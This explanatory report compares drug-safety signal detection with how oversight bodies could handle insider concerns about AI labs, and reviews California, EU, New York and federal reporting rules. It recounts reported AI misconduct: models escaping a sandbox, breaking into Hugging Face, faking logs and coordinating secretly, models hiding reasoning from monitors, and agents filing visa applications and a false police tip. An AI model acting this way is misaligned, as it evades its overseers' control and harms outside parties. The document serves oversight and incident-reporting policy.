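# How to turn vague insider concerns about AI labs into usable safety signals

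## What a safety signal is and how drug regulators arrive at one

People who work at frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, sometimes believe that something there is unsafe well before they can prove it. Many will speak only if their names stay hidden. An oversight body is a public authority, or an independent office with a public mandate, that receives such reports and can act on them or refer them. The reports it receives are short and partial, and it has to decide which ones deserve its time even though it mostly cannot check them from outside.

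Drug regulators have worked with this kind of material since the 1960s. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after approval, depends heavily on reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a drug caused harm but usually cannot show it. Regulators try to pick out safety signals from these reports. A safety signal is information that makes a new danger likely enough to be worth checking, but it does not establish that the drug did harm.

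### Why regulators need voluntary reports

Before a regulator approves a drug, its maker tests it in clinical trials. These enrol limited numbers, run for a limited time and leave out many kinds of patient, so they can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear, as Lakhan notes in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* (2026). Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it during trials. The chance that the trials contain even one case is 1 − 0.9999^3000, or about 26%, and a single case would probably be mistaken for chance. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will suffer liver failure, most of them in different hospitals, under doctors who each see one case. Voluntary reporting is a way to collect those doctors' suspicions in one place.

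The thalidomide disaster persuaded governments that they needed a system for collecting reports of suspected drug harms. Companies sold thalidomide as a sedative from the late 1950s, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It is usually estimated to have harmed about 10,000 unborn children, many of whom had severely shortened limbs. In December 1961, *The Lancet* printed a short letter from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who had seen such defects in babies whose mothers had taken the drug. He asked whether other readers had seen them too, but no international system existed to collect such reports. The World Health Organization (WHO) set one up in 1968. Its database, VigiBase, held over 40 million reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2024, according to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database in the journal *Drug Safety*.

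The research also frequently refers to two other databases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) and is now moving it to AEMS, a new platform it launched on 11 March 2026. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance and reports its size in the *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) gives comparable counts for the other two databases.

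| Database | Run by | Reports | Remaining after merging | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for WHO | 42.4 million (end of 2025) | 39.5 million | Panajotovikj and Mestres |
| EudraVigilance | EMA | over 31.2 million (March 2026) | nearly 17.9 million | EMA |
| FAERS | FDA | 26.3 million (end of 2025) | 20.3 million | Panajotovikj and Mestres |

These numbers are less precise than they look. EMA's lower figure combines first reports with later follow-ups on the same case, while the other two come from a program that removes duplicates. Adding the rows would count many reports twice, since VigiBase already contains more than half of FAERS. Lakhan found 32.8 million FAERS reports on the FDA's dashboard in March 2026, about ten weeks after the 26.3 million count. The FDA receives about two million reports a year, so most of that gap must come from differences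 in how the reports were counted.

### One report, from arrival to decision

Suppose a hospital doctor sees a patient's liver fail two weeks after the patient started a new arthritis drug. The doctor can report the case to the manufacturer, the national regulator or, in some countries, a regional centre. In the United States, most reports go through manufacturers. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, write that FAERS, the US regulator's adverse event database, receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public.

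The rules for handling the doctor's report are much the same across the major drug markets, because regulators and industry negotiate them jointly. The current version is EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the European Union in March 2026. It requires whoever takes the report to keep the doctor's own description and label any evaluation added to it. Sending an unsolicited report counts as suspecting that the drug caused the liver failure, so the doctor does not have to say so. If the reaction is both serious and absent from the product's official information, the manufacturer has 15 calendar days to pass the report on.

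That clock starts once the report has four elements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. "Identifiable" means that there is enough information to indicate a real person, even without a name. A patient's age group, sex or initials are enough, as is a reporter's profession or workplace. A username on an internet forum is not enough by itself. If a doctor writes that "a few patients experienced" dizziness, the company has no case until it can tie the dizziness to one particular patient. According to EMA, requiring an identifiable patient and reporter helps staff avoid counting a case twice, confirm that the report is authentic, and go back with questions.

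Staff should keep a report that lacks one of the four elements and try to obtain the missing one. Second-hand accounts also count as incomplete, so staff should follow them up in the same way. The threshold is deliberately low. Meeting it establishes that there is a case to look at but does not make the report more credible, and whether the reporter is right is assessed later.

Next, somebody translates the account into standard terms. One doctor may write that the patient turned yellow and another that the liver had failed, and a computer will not connect the two unless both descriptions are coded in a shared vocabulary. Drug safety uses MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 24,537 of its terms in use across the four databases they compared. Coding makes reports countable but loses detail, so the free-text story stays attached to the codes.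 Ball and Dal Pan observe that it often holds valuable information missing from the coded fields.

The next step is to search for duplicates. The patient and the doctor may both have reported the liver failure, or the doctor may have told both the manufacturer and the regulator. If the case appears in a medical journal, several manufacturers may each report it. Panajotovikj and Mestres looked for pairs of reports that matched on details such as the drugs, the reactions, the timing, and the patient's age and sex, allowing one missing entry or a one-character difference in certain fields. Their method removed about 23% of the reports in FAERS. They acknowledge that any such method will remove some genuine reports and miss some duplicates.

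Only now does the search for signals begin. Reviewers read individual reports, or run statistics over the whole database, or do both, depending on how much data they have. (The usual statistic, disproportionality analysis, tests whether one kind of reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.) If the liver failure catches a reviewer's attention, it becomes a potential signal and goes on to validation. Under EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), the people who validate it look at three matters:

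- whether the problem is already known, for instance because the product information lists it or an earlier review dealt with it;
- how strong the evidence is, which includes the number of cases left after removing duplicates, whether the timing fits, whether something else could explain the cases, and whether a plausible mechanism exists;
- how much it matters to patients, given the severity of the reaction and whether they recover.

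In the European Union, a validated signal then needs confirmation. A designated national expert or member state has 30 days to decide whether the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, EMA's expert committee on drug safety, should take it up. The committee decides how urgent the signal is, but in practice prioritisation happens at every stage, so a reviewer who suspects a threat to many patients should raise the alarm without waiting for the committee. Assessment comes next, and is the first stage at which anyone tries to bring together all the available evidence, from laboratory work to clinical studies. If the evidence supports the suspicion, regulators can add a warning, restrict who may take the drug, or withdraw it from the market.

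Few suspicions get that far. In 2025 EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports about drugs already in use, and EMA staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, drawn from the database and other sources such as scientific journals. The committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 validated by EMA and 27 by national regulators. About one potential signal therefore reached the committee through EMA for every 36 that its staff examined. This is only a rough success rate, because the 1,201 cover only drugs with an EU-wide approval and a review that starts in December may not reach the committee until the next year.

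### What calling something a signal commits anyone to

EMA defines a signal as information from one or more sources that suggests a new, possibly causal link between a treatment and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that somebody judges to be "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". Nearly every part of this definition matters for a body that deals with thin evidence. One source can be enough, and the link need only be possible. A known problem that turns out to be more frequent or more severe than people thought counts as new. Somebody also has to judge that the information justifies checking, so data alone are not a signal.

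The standard of proof is therefore the one needed to justify an investigation, even after a signal is confirmed. Confirmation means that the committee should discuss the signal, but it does not imply that the drug caused the harm. EMA calls a signal refuted when an assessment fails to support it, meaning that nobody can establish a causal link "at that point in time", though later evidence can reopen the matter.

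A safety signal must be new, and *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by pharmacovigilance researchers in Italy and Sweden, raises the question of whom it must be new to. A side effect that surprises a doctor may already be known to the regulator. European practice is to check the official product information. AI labs' internal models have no equivalent document, so an oversight body would have to decide whether a hazard counts as new when the lab's managers know about it but the public authority does not. It surely should, since the body exists to learn about such hazards.

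The FDA similarly warns users of its public database that the reports are unverified, that a report does not establish that the product caused the event, and that the reports cannot be used to calculate how often a reaction occurs. An oversight body that published or leaked a count of "safety reports" per AI lab would invite the misreading that the FDA is trying to prevent.

### Concerns, near misses and incidents

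Several things that people confuse in everyday speech need separate names. A *concern* is a statement that something is or may become unsafe, whether or not anything has happened. An *incident* is an event that has caused harm, though some definitions also include events that only raised the risk of harm. A *near miss* is an error or failure that could have caused harm but did not, as when a pharmacist fills the wrong vial and a nurse notices at the bedside. Any of these can be the subject of a *report*, which is *spontaneous* if the sender chose to make it without being asked by a study or survey. A *signal* is the receiving body's interpretation of one or more reports. An *established risk* is a harm that the regulator, after assessment, accepts the drug can cause.

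Drug reporting nearly always starts from an event in a patient. This is where it fits AI labs worst, since an insider may be worried about a system that has not yet hurt anyone. But where a region requires reports of near misses, EMA drops the identifiable patient and asks for the other three elements. Findings that involve no patient, such as an animal study suggesting that a drug could cause cancer in people, have a separate route. A company should tell the regulator about them as soon as possible, although they can never become case reports. Much of what AI insiders know, such as a worrying test result, is more like the animal study than an event in a patient.

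A report is *anonymous* if even the body that receives it doesn't know who sent it, and *confidential* if the body knows but hides the name from everyone else. Drug regulators accept reporters who want to stay anonymous, as long as the company knows that an individual reporter exists. But anonymity can defeat the purposes of requiring an identifiable reporter. Two anonymous messages may come from the same person, the body cannot confirm that the sender ever worked at the lab, and it may have no way to ask questions. An online mailbox where both sides can write without names would let the body ask questions but wouldn't solve the other two problems. Confidential reports avoid all three, but insiders must trust people they don't know with information that could damage their careers.

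### An invented message

Suppose an oversight body receives this message through a web form, and the sender has left every other box empty: "The new internal model keeps getting out of its test environment and leadership plays it down." An internal model is one that a lab uses itself and has not released. A test environment is a sealed-off computer system where staff can watch what a model does without letting it affect anything outside.

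The message has no identifiable reporter by the drug standard, because it doesn't give the sender's job title, team or employer. It's also unclear whether the sender saw the model get out or heard about it from someone else, and a second-hand account would be incomplete even with a name on it. The sender could fix both problems without revealing who they are by adding one line, such as "I work on the evaluation team and saw the logs."

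The message only partly identifies the suspected product. "The new internal model" may well refer to a single system at a given lab, but the message does not name the lab. Drug companies face a similar problem when a journal article gives a drug's active ingredient but not its brand. Under EMA's default rule, a company must presume the product is its own unless it can rule that out. No comparable rule applies to AI labs here, so the oversight body would have to ask which lab is meant.

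The suspected event is the strongest part of the message, but "getting out" could mean anything from reading a file outside the permitted folder to copying itself onto another machine, and MedDRA's medical terms would not help to code it. "Keeps" implies several occasions, but the message describes none of them. As with the few dizzy patients, a drug-safety officer would ask for one particular occasion, with a rough date.

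Nobody in the message has come to harm, so it also lacks a patient. This is the least important gap. If the model got out and did no damage, the episodes are near misses, and the drug rules don't require a patient for those. The episodes might even count as incidents under the wider definitions.

When it arrives, the message is a report of a concern that includes some undated near misses. It becomes a signal only if the oversight body judges the concern likely enough to be worth checking, and the body could decide either way even if elements are missing.

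The last five words, "and leadership plays it down", match none of the four elements. They concern how people behaved. An investigator could look for evidence of the escapes in computer logs, and for evidence that leadership played them down in emails and meeting minutes. Either claim could be true without the other. The FDA plans to accept whistleblower submissions and reports of regulatory misconduct through AEMS, the platform that handles reports of side effects, but it lists them as separate kinds of submission. An oversight body that received this message should open a separate file for each claim.

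## What AI lab insiders report and who receives it

Current and former staff of frontier AI labs signed an open letter calling for whistleblower protections and, CalMatters reports, "an adverse event reporting system" like the one drug regulators run. California and the European Union now have channels for reports about AI, and the US federal government began to design one in October 2026. These channels mostly suit reports of events that have already happened or laws that have already been broken, but insiders' concerns often involve neither.

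### Five kinds of concern

An insider is a current or former employee, a contractor or an outside evaluator who knows things about a lab that the public doesn't. Insiders' concerns fall into roughly five kinds: an event that happened, a hazardous condition, a broken commitment or false public statement, a forecast of danger, and distrust of leadership. One message can mix several kinds, which are worth separating because they call for different evidence and some can't be settled.

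In the best-documented event so far, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anything. The models ran in a sandbox, a sealed test environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

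Events like this leave traces in more than one place, so somebody with access can usually establish whether they happened. But the lab's own logs may not be enough, so an investigator would want Hugging Face's records as well as OpenAI's. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found a board where they could leave each other messages, and 700 had joined the attack.

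The flaw in the package service was a hazardous condition until the models exploited it, meaning that it could lead to harm but had not yet done so. An engineer who warned in the spring that the sandbox had one untested way out would have been reporting a hazardous condition. Reviewers can often settle such a concern by inspection, because the condition still exists. They could examine the service or have a capable model try to break out under supervision. An escape would confirm the concern, but a failed attempt would tell them less, because a stronger model might find a route that this one missed.

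Documents matter most when an insider reports a broken commitment or a false public statement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law, SB 53, with its model GPT-5.3 Codex. The group argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity in the rules before the release, Fortune (2026) reported. The Midas Project made its allegation from outside the company, whereas an insider could report whether the lab did what its published plan promised. A reviewer would then compare the plan with dated internal records, and any remaining dispute would be about how to read the plan. Labs also change their promises openly, which is different from breaking them. KQED cites a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened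 or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED about having worried before the breach that models would become good enough to cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on. Herbert-Voss left partly because this was hard to defend against. The forecast came true with the breach, but nobody could have confirmed it from logs beforehand. A reviewer who receives a forecast can ask what the sender expects to see first and check whether it has started to happen. A single forecast that came true, and that Herbert-Voss recounted to a journalist afterwards, is weak evidence of how often such forecasts are right.

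Distrust of leadership is the hardest concern to settle, because it is about motives and judgement. The invented message about the escaping model, for example, ended by accusing leadership of playing the problem down. No record can establish that an executive cares too little about safety. But distrust usually comes from particular events, so a reviewer can ask which test result the executive dismissed, on what date, and who else was in the meeting. An answer gives the reviewer an event to check, even if the wider judgement stays open.

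### What more than two dozen sources told Axios

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the largest collection of such concerns from unnamed people so far that year. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Most of their statements fit one of the five kinds, though a few fit two.

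| What the sources said | Kind of concern | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests | Events, without dates | Test logs and the labs' internal incident records |
| The most advanced models hide their reasoning, or write a cover story to satisfy monitors | Hazardous condition | Comparing what the models wrote with what they did, over many runs |
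| Researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models | Hazardous condition | Tests of the existing safeguards by people outside the team that built them |
| Many employees no longer believe that the internal models can be released safely | Hazardous condition, as an opinion about other people's opinions | A confidential staff survey for what employees believe; safety tests for whether they are right |
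| Models that are smarter than people will succeed in tricking them | Forecast | Nothing yet, though tests of deception in current models would help |
| Executives will choose profits over safety | Distrust, phrased as a forecast | Records of past decisions in which the two conflicted |
| Executives are out of touch with how severe the risks are | Distrust | What staff told executives, when, and what the executives did next |

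Mills attaches the figure of two dozen to the claim that many employees doubt the models can be released safely. The warning that smarter models will trick people comes from one researcher, and "multiple" employees called executives out of touch. Some of the sources on whether to keep training new models work outside the two companies. Some insiders think the control problem is fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models entirely. An oversight body that received all this would have several different concerns rather than two dozen reports of one problem, and it would not know how many people held most of them.

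In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. As Mills quotes them, both replies are about policy, and neither confirms or denies that a model was hard to contain in a particular test, which is the statement in the table that an investigator could most easily check.

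None of the seven statements alleges that a lab broke a published commitment, although that is what California's law covers most clearly.

### Whom California protects, and for saying what

The California Legislature's SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have further duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other labs have probably passed both thresholds since.

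The law's new protection applies to "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this could include only a few members of a lab's safety team or much of its staff, including anyone who works on information security, and that a court may have to decide. Both readings exclude contractors and outside evaluators, whom labs rely on for safety testing, although a long-term, full-time contractor might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

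A covered employee may report two things: that the developer has violated SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The second route is the new one, because it doesn't require that anyone has broken a law. But the threshold is high. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

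- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, nor would a risk of hundreds of deaths at different times and through different channels. An insider with a concern has to estimate how many deaths the risk could cause, which perhaps nobody at the lab knows.

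The law also sets a lower standard of belief for reporting than for protection from retaliation. Large developers must run an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously if they believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a danger or a violation. To be protected from retaliation, they must have "reasonable cause to believe" it. An employee who sincerely repeats what a colleague said at lunch meets the good-faith standard, but one who has read the logs is much more likely to have reasonable cause. LawAI concludes that if the lab identifies and fires the employee who repeated the colleague's account, that employee has no retaliation claim under this part of SB 53, even though the law allowed them to use the channel.

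The lab does have some useful duties when it receives an internal report. It must update the sender every month on its investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. The quarterly rule doesn't apply to an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report.

Outside the lab, two California offices receive reports. The Attorney General receives covered employees' reports and is the only official who can sue for violations of the law's transparency rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Covered employees can also use the state's whistleblower hotline, which the Attorney General operates. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. It must review developers' reports and "may" review the public's. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence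 Act (TFAIA)*, the Cal OES page for its online portal, offers two types of submission, one for critical safety incidents and one for labs' periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. An incident report must include the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, but the sender's identity is not among the required items.

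SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the problem. It doesn't list California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) among these recipients. An older section of California's Labor Code protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of law, including SB 53. So an engineer who isn't a covered employee can safely report to an agency that a lab lied about its safety plan, but may have no protection for reporting that a model is dangerous. If a lab retaliates, the fine is at most $10,000, though the employee can also sue for damages.

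It is also unclear what would happen after a report of danger. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, that OES has no clear power to make a company change course, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats how to triage incident information as one of the design choices involved in putting the law into practice.

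### How the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

A developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
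- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. An OES spokesperson added that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The first three situations are easy to rule out because nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

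The fourth is less clear. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. One could argue that this was reportable, provided it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but state officials evidently took a narrower view of what must be reported.

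The same threshold affects insiders. An employee is protected for reporting that the lab failed to report an incident, but if the incident doesn't qualify, the lab had no duty to report it and so committed no violation. The employee is then protected only for reporting a catastrophic danger, and only if they are a covered employee. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. An employee who noticed it then would have had to judge whether agents that misbehaved in a test could one day cause a billion dollars of damage.

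The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it gave access to. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could study only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. An insider would have been one of the few people able to supply the missing information.

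California's Attorney General still sued OpenAI over the breach in November 2026, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Two days after that story appeared, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. OpenAI also wants a tougher law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. These are proposals, and the threshold that the breach did not meet is still in force as of December 2026.

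### Disagreement over what counts as an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares California's definition with several others, which differ mainly on whether harm must already have happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition, which many policymakers borrow, requires actual harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts "near harm" events. The EU AI Act's term "serious incident" covers only severe harms that have occurred, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California mostly requires harm but makes an exception for deceptive models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events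 that could have caused harm.

The US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) define a control incident in a way that doesn't depend on harm. Under their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI, a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the means of keeping humans in charge. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify, since OpenAI had told its models to hack but not to leave the sandbox. If an attacker had tricked the models into leaving, the agencies would not treat the models' actions as the main cause of a control incident. They also define a near-miss as an event that fell short of a control incident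 but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The definition determines whether a message like the invented one, about a model that "keeps getting out of its test environment", reports an incident. The federal definition counts each significant escape as an incident, while the OECD's does not count an escape unless it causes damage.

### Europe, other US states and the federal government

The European Commission's AI Office runs a whistleblower tool that lets it ask follow-up questions of people who report anonymously. They can submit a report and documents in any EU language without giving a name, then use a secure inbox to answer questions and follow the report's progress. The tool is open to anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose AI models, which seems to include contractors and outside evaluators. It covers only harmful practices and other violations of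 the AI Act. A separate complaint tool handles alleged infringements.

OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research group GovAI, adds that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn across the industry.

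New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). That deadline is much shorter than California's, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version of the act uses California's definition of such an incident. If New York's officials interpret it as California's did, a breach like the Hugging Face one would fall below their threshold too. Insiders in New York may get more help from the state's older, general whistleblower law, which LawAI says covers contractors and dangers to even one person. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to New York's new regulation by calling for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models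 could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). Auditors could in principle check some of the hazardous conditions that insiders describe, but only once a year unless a state asks for more.

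The federal process began with different events. In early October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and looked for the real one when the practice form failed to load. None of the applications went through. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

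The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that it did not say what would happen to a company that stayed silent. Days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the reporting process. The guidance with the control-incident definition, which came out the next day, is voluntary, so it is hard to say how binding the federal process is. Everything announced about the process concerns what companies should tell the government, and an employee who thinks their company is hiding an incident has no obvious place in it.

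### Inside the labs and at non-profits

Labs also run their own reporting channels. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked several labs about them, and OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered in detail. All four said their policies allow anonymous reports, protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, and let investigators look into senior management without asking management first. Three of the policies cover pressure to compromise safety standards or suppress concerns, as well as credible safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken, while the fourth covers only violations of law. Two of the policies cover misleading statements to regulators, the public or evaluators.

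By the labs' own descriptions of their policies, some of these internal channels accept more kinds of concern than any government channel does, but the labs' answers don't show how they treat the reports they receive. At least two of the labs set no deadlines for responding, while another promises to acknowledge a report within seven days, give updates within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. Someone who distrusts a lab's leadership also has good reason not to report that concern through a channel that leadership pays for.

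Two non-profit services help people who have not decided whether to report. Third Opinion, run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, puts insiders' questions to independent experts, so an employee can learn whether a worry seems justified without sharing confidential material. Psst lets tech workers deposit information in an encrypted online safe. Its staff can look for other deposits about the same problem and put the people who made them in touch with each other, with legal support. That could help someone who knows only a small part of the story, although matching deposits may come from the same office rumour. Neither service can demand a lab's records, so an authority, a court or a journalist still has to pursue anything they find.

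### Concerns that no public channel is built to receive

An insider who wants to tell a public authority about a concern will find that much depends on its kind.

| Kind of concern | California OES | California Attorney General | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that happened | If it meets the definition of a critical safety incident | If it reveals a violation of law or a catastrophic danger | If it may violate the AI Act |
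| Hazardous condition | No | If a covered employee thinks the danger is catastrophic | If it may violate the AI Act |
| Broken commitment or false statement | No | Yes, if it violates SB 53 | If it may violate the AI Act |
| Forecast of danger | No | Only if it describes a specific catastrophic danger from that developer | No |
| Distrust of leadership | No | Only if it includes a violation of law | No |

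No public channel exists specifically for reporting distrust of leadership. Only California accepts forecasts, and only if the sender can tie them to one company and a specific danger. The researcher who told Axios that smarter models will trick people was describing the direction of the whole field, so no state official could treat the warning as a report about a particular lab. Hazardous conditions are somewhat easier to report, but none of these systems accepts reports of a moderately dangerous condition that breaks no rule. Most of the statements Axios collected are of these three kinds. Staff at an oversight body might reasonably decline to investigate a bare forecast or a complaint about an executive's attitude, but if they never receive it, they can't ask follow-up questions that might produce a date, a document or a test result.

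It is also impossible to say how much people use the existing channels, because no authority that runs one appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. The OES portal page and the Commission's page about its tool give no numbers. SB 53 requires OES to publish summaries of critical safety incidents and the Attorney General to publish summaries of covered employees' reports, both starting 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, lists the Attorney General's summary as due on that date, with nothing filed so far.

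Even those summaries will leave out a good deal. Each has to cover only the reports the office has reviewed, which may be fewer than it received, and OES does not have to review reports from the public. A low figure from OES could mean that incidents are rare, that the threshold is too high to catch them, or that labs are not complying. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

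## Underreporting: why few reports do not mean few problems

A regulator that receives few reports about a drug can't tell from the number alone whether the drug is safe or doctors who saw its harms didn't report them. Drug-safety researchers have spent decades measuring how much goes unreported and testing ways to increase reporting. Their work is directly relevant to the report counts that California is due to publish from January 2027, although AI insiders have reasons to stay silent that few doctors have.

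### Measuring what nobody reported

The underreporting rate is the share of problems found by a thorough search that never reached the reporting system. If researchers find 100 cases of a drug reaction and the regulator has reports of six, the rate is 94%.

Researchers usually search thoroughly through intensive monitoring, which means following a group of patients closely, or reading every medical record on a ward, and then checking which of the reactions they found also appear in the regulator's database. The share that appears varies widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. The study found 674 episodes over six years, and the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian centre, staff had filed reports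 for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

Researchers can compare rates when they cannot match individual cases. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares two rates for two kinds of eye drops: spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold, and reactions per 10,000 daily doses used in a study that actively followed patients.

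Both methods miss any reaction that the searchers also overlooked. Capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count wild animals, tries to estimate those cases too. It needs two separate lists. For example, hospital records in a region might show 60 cases of liver failure from a drug, while the regulator has reports of 20, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The hospital records caught 12 of the regulator's 20 cases, or 60%. If they also caught 60% of all cases, there are 100 in total. In general, with lists of n₁ and n₂ cases and m cases on both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Here the two lists together contain 68 different cases, so about 32 are on neither, and the regulator's underreporting rate is 80%.

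The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. Real lists often break this assumption because severe cases tend to appear on both. For example, if half of 100 true cases are severe, and each list catches 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, then each list has 50 cases and the two share 34. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 cases, which misses about a quarter of the true total.

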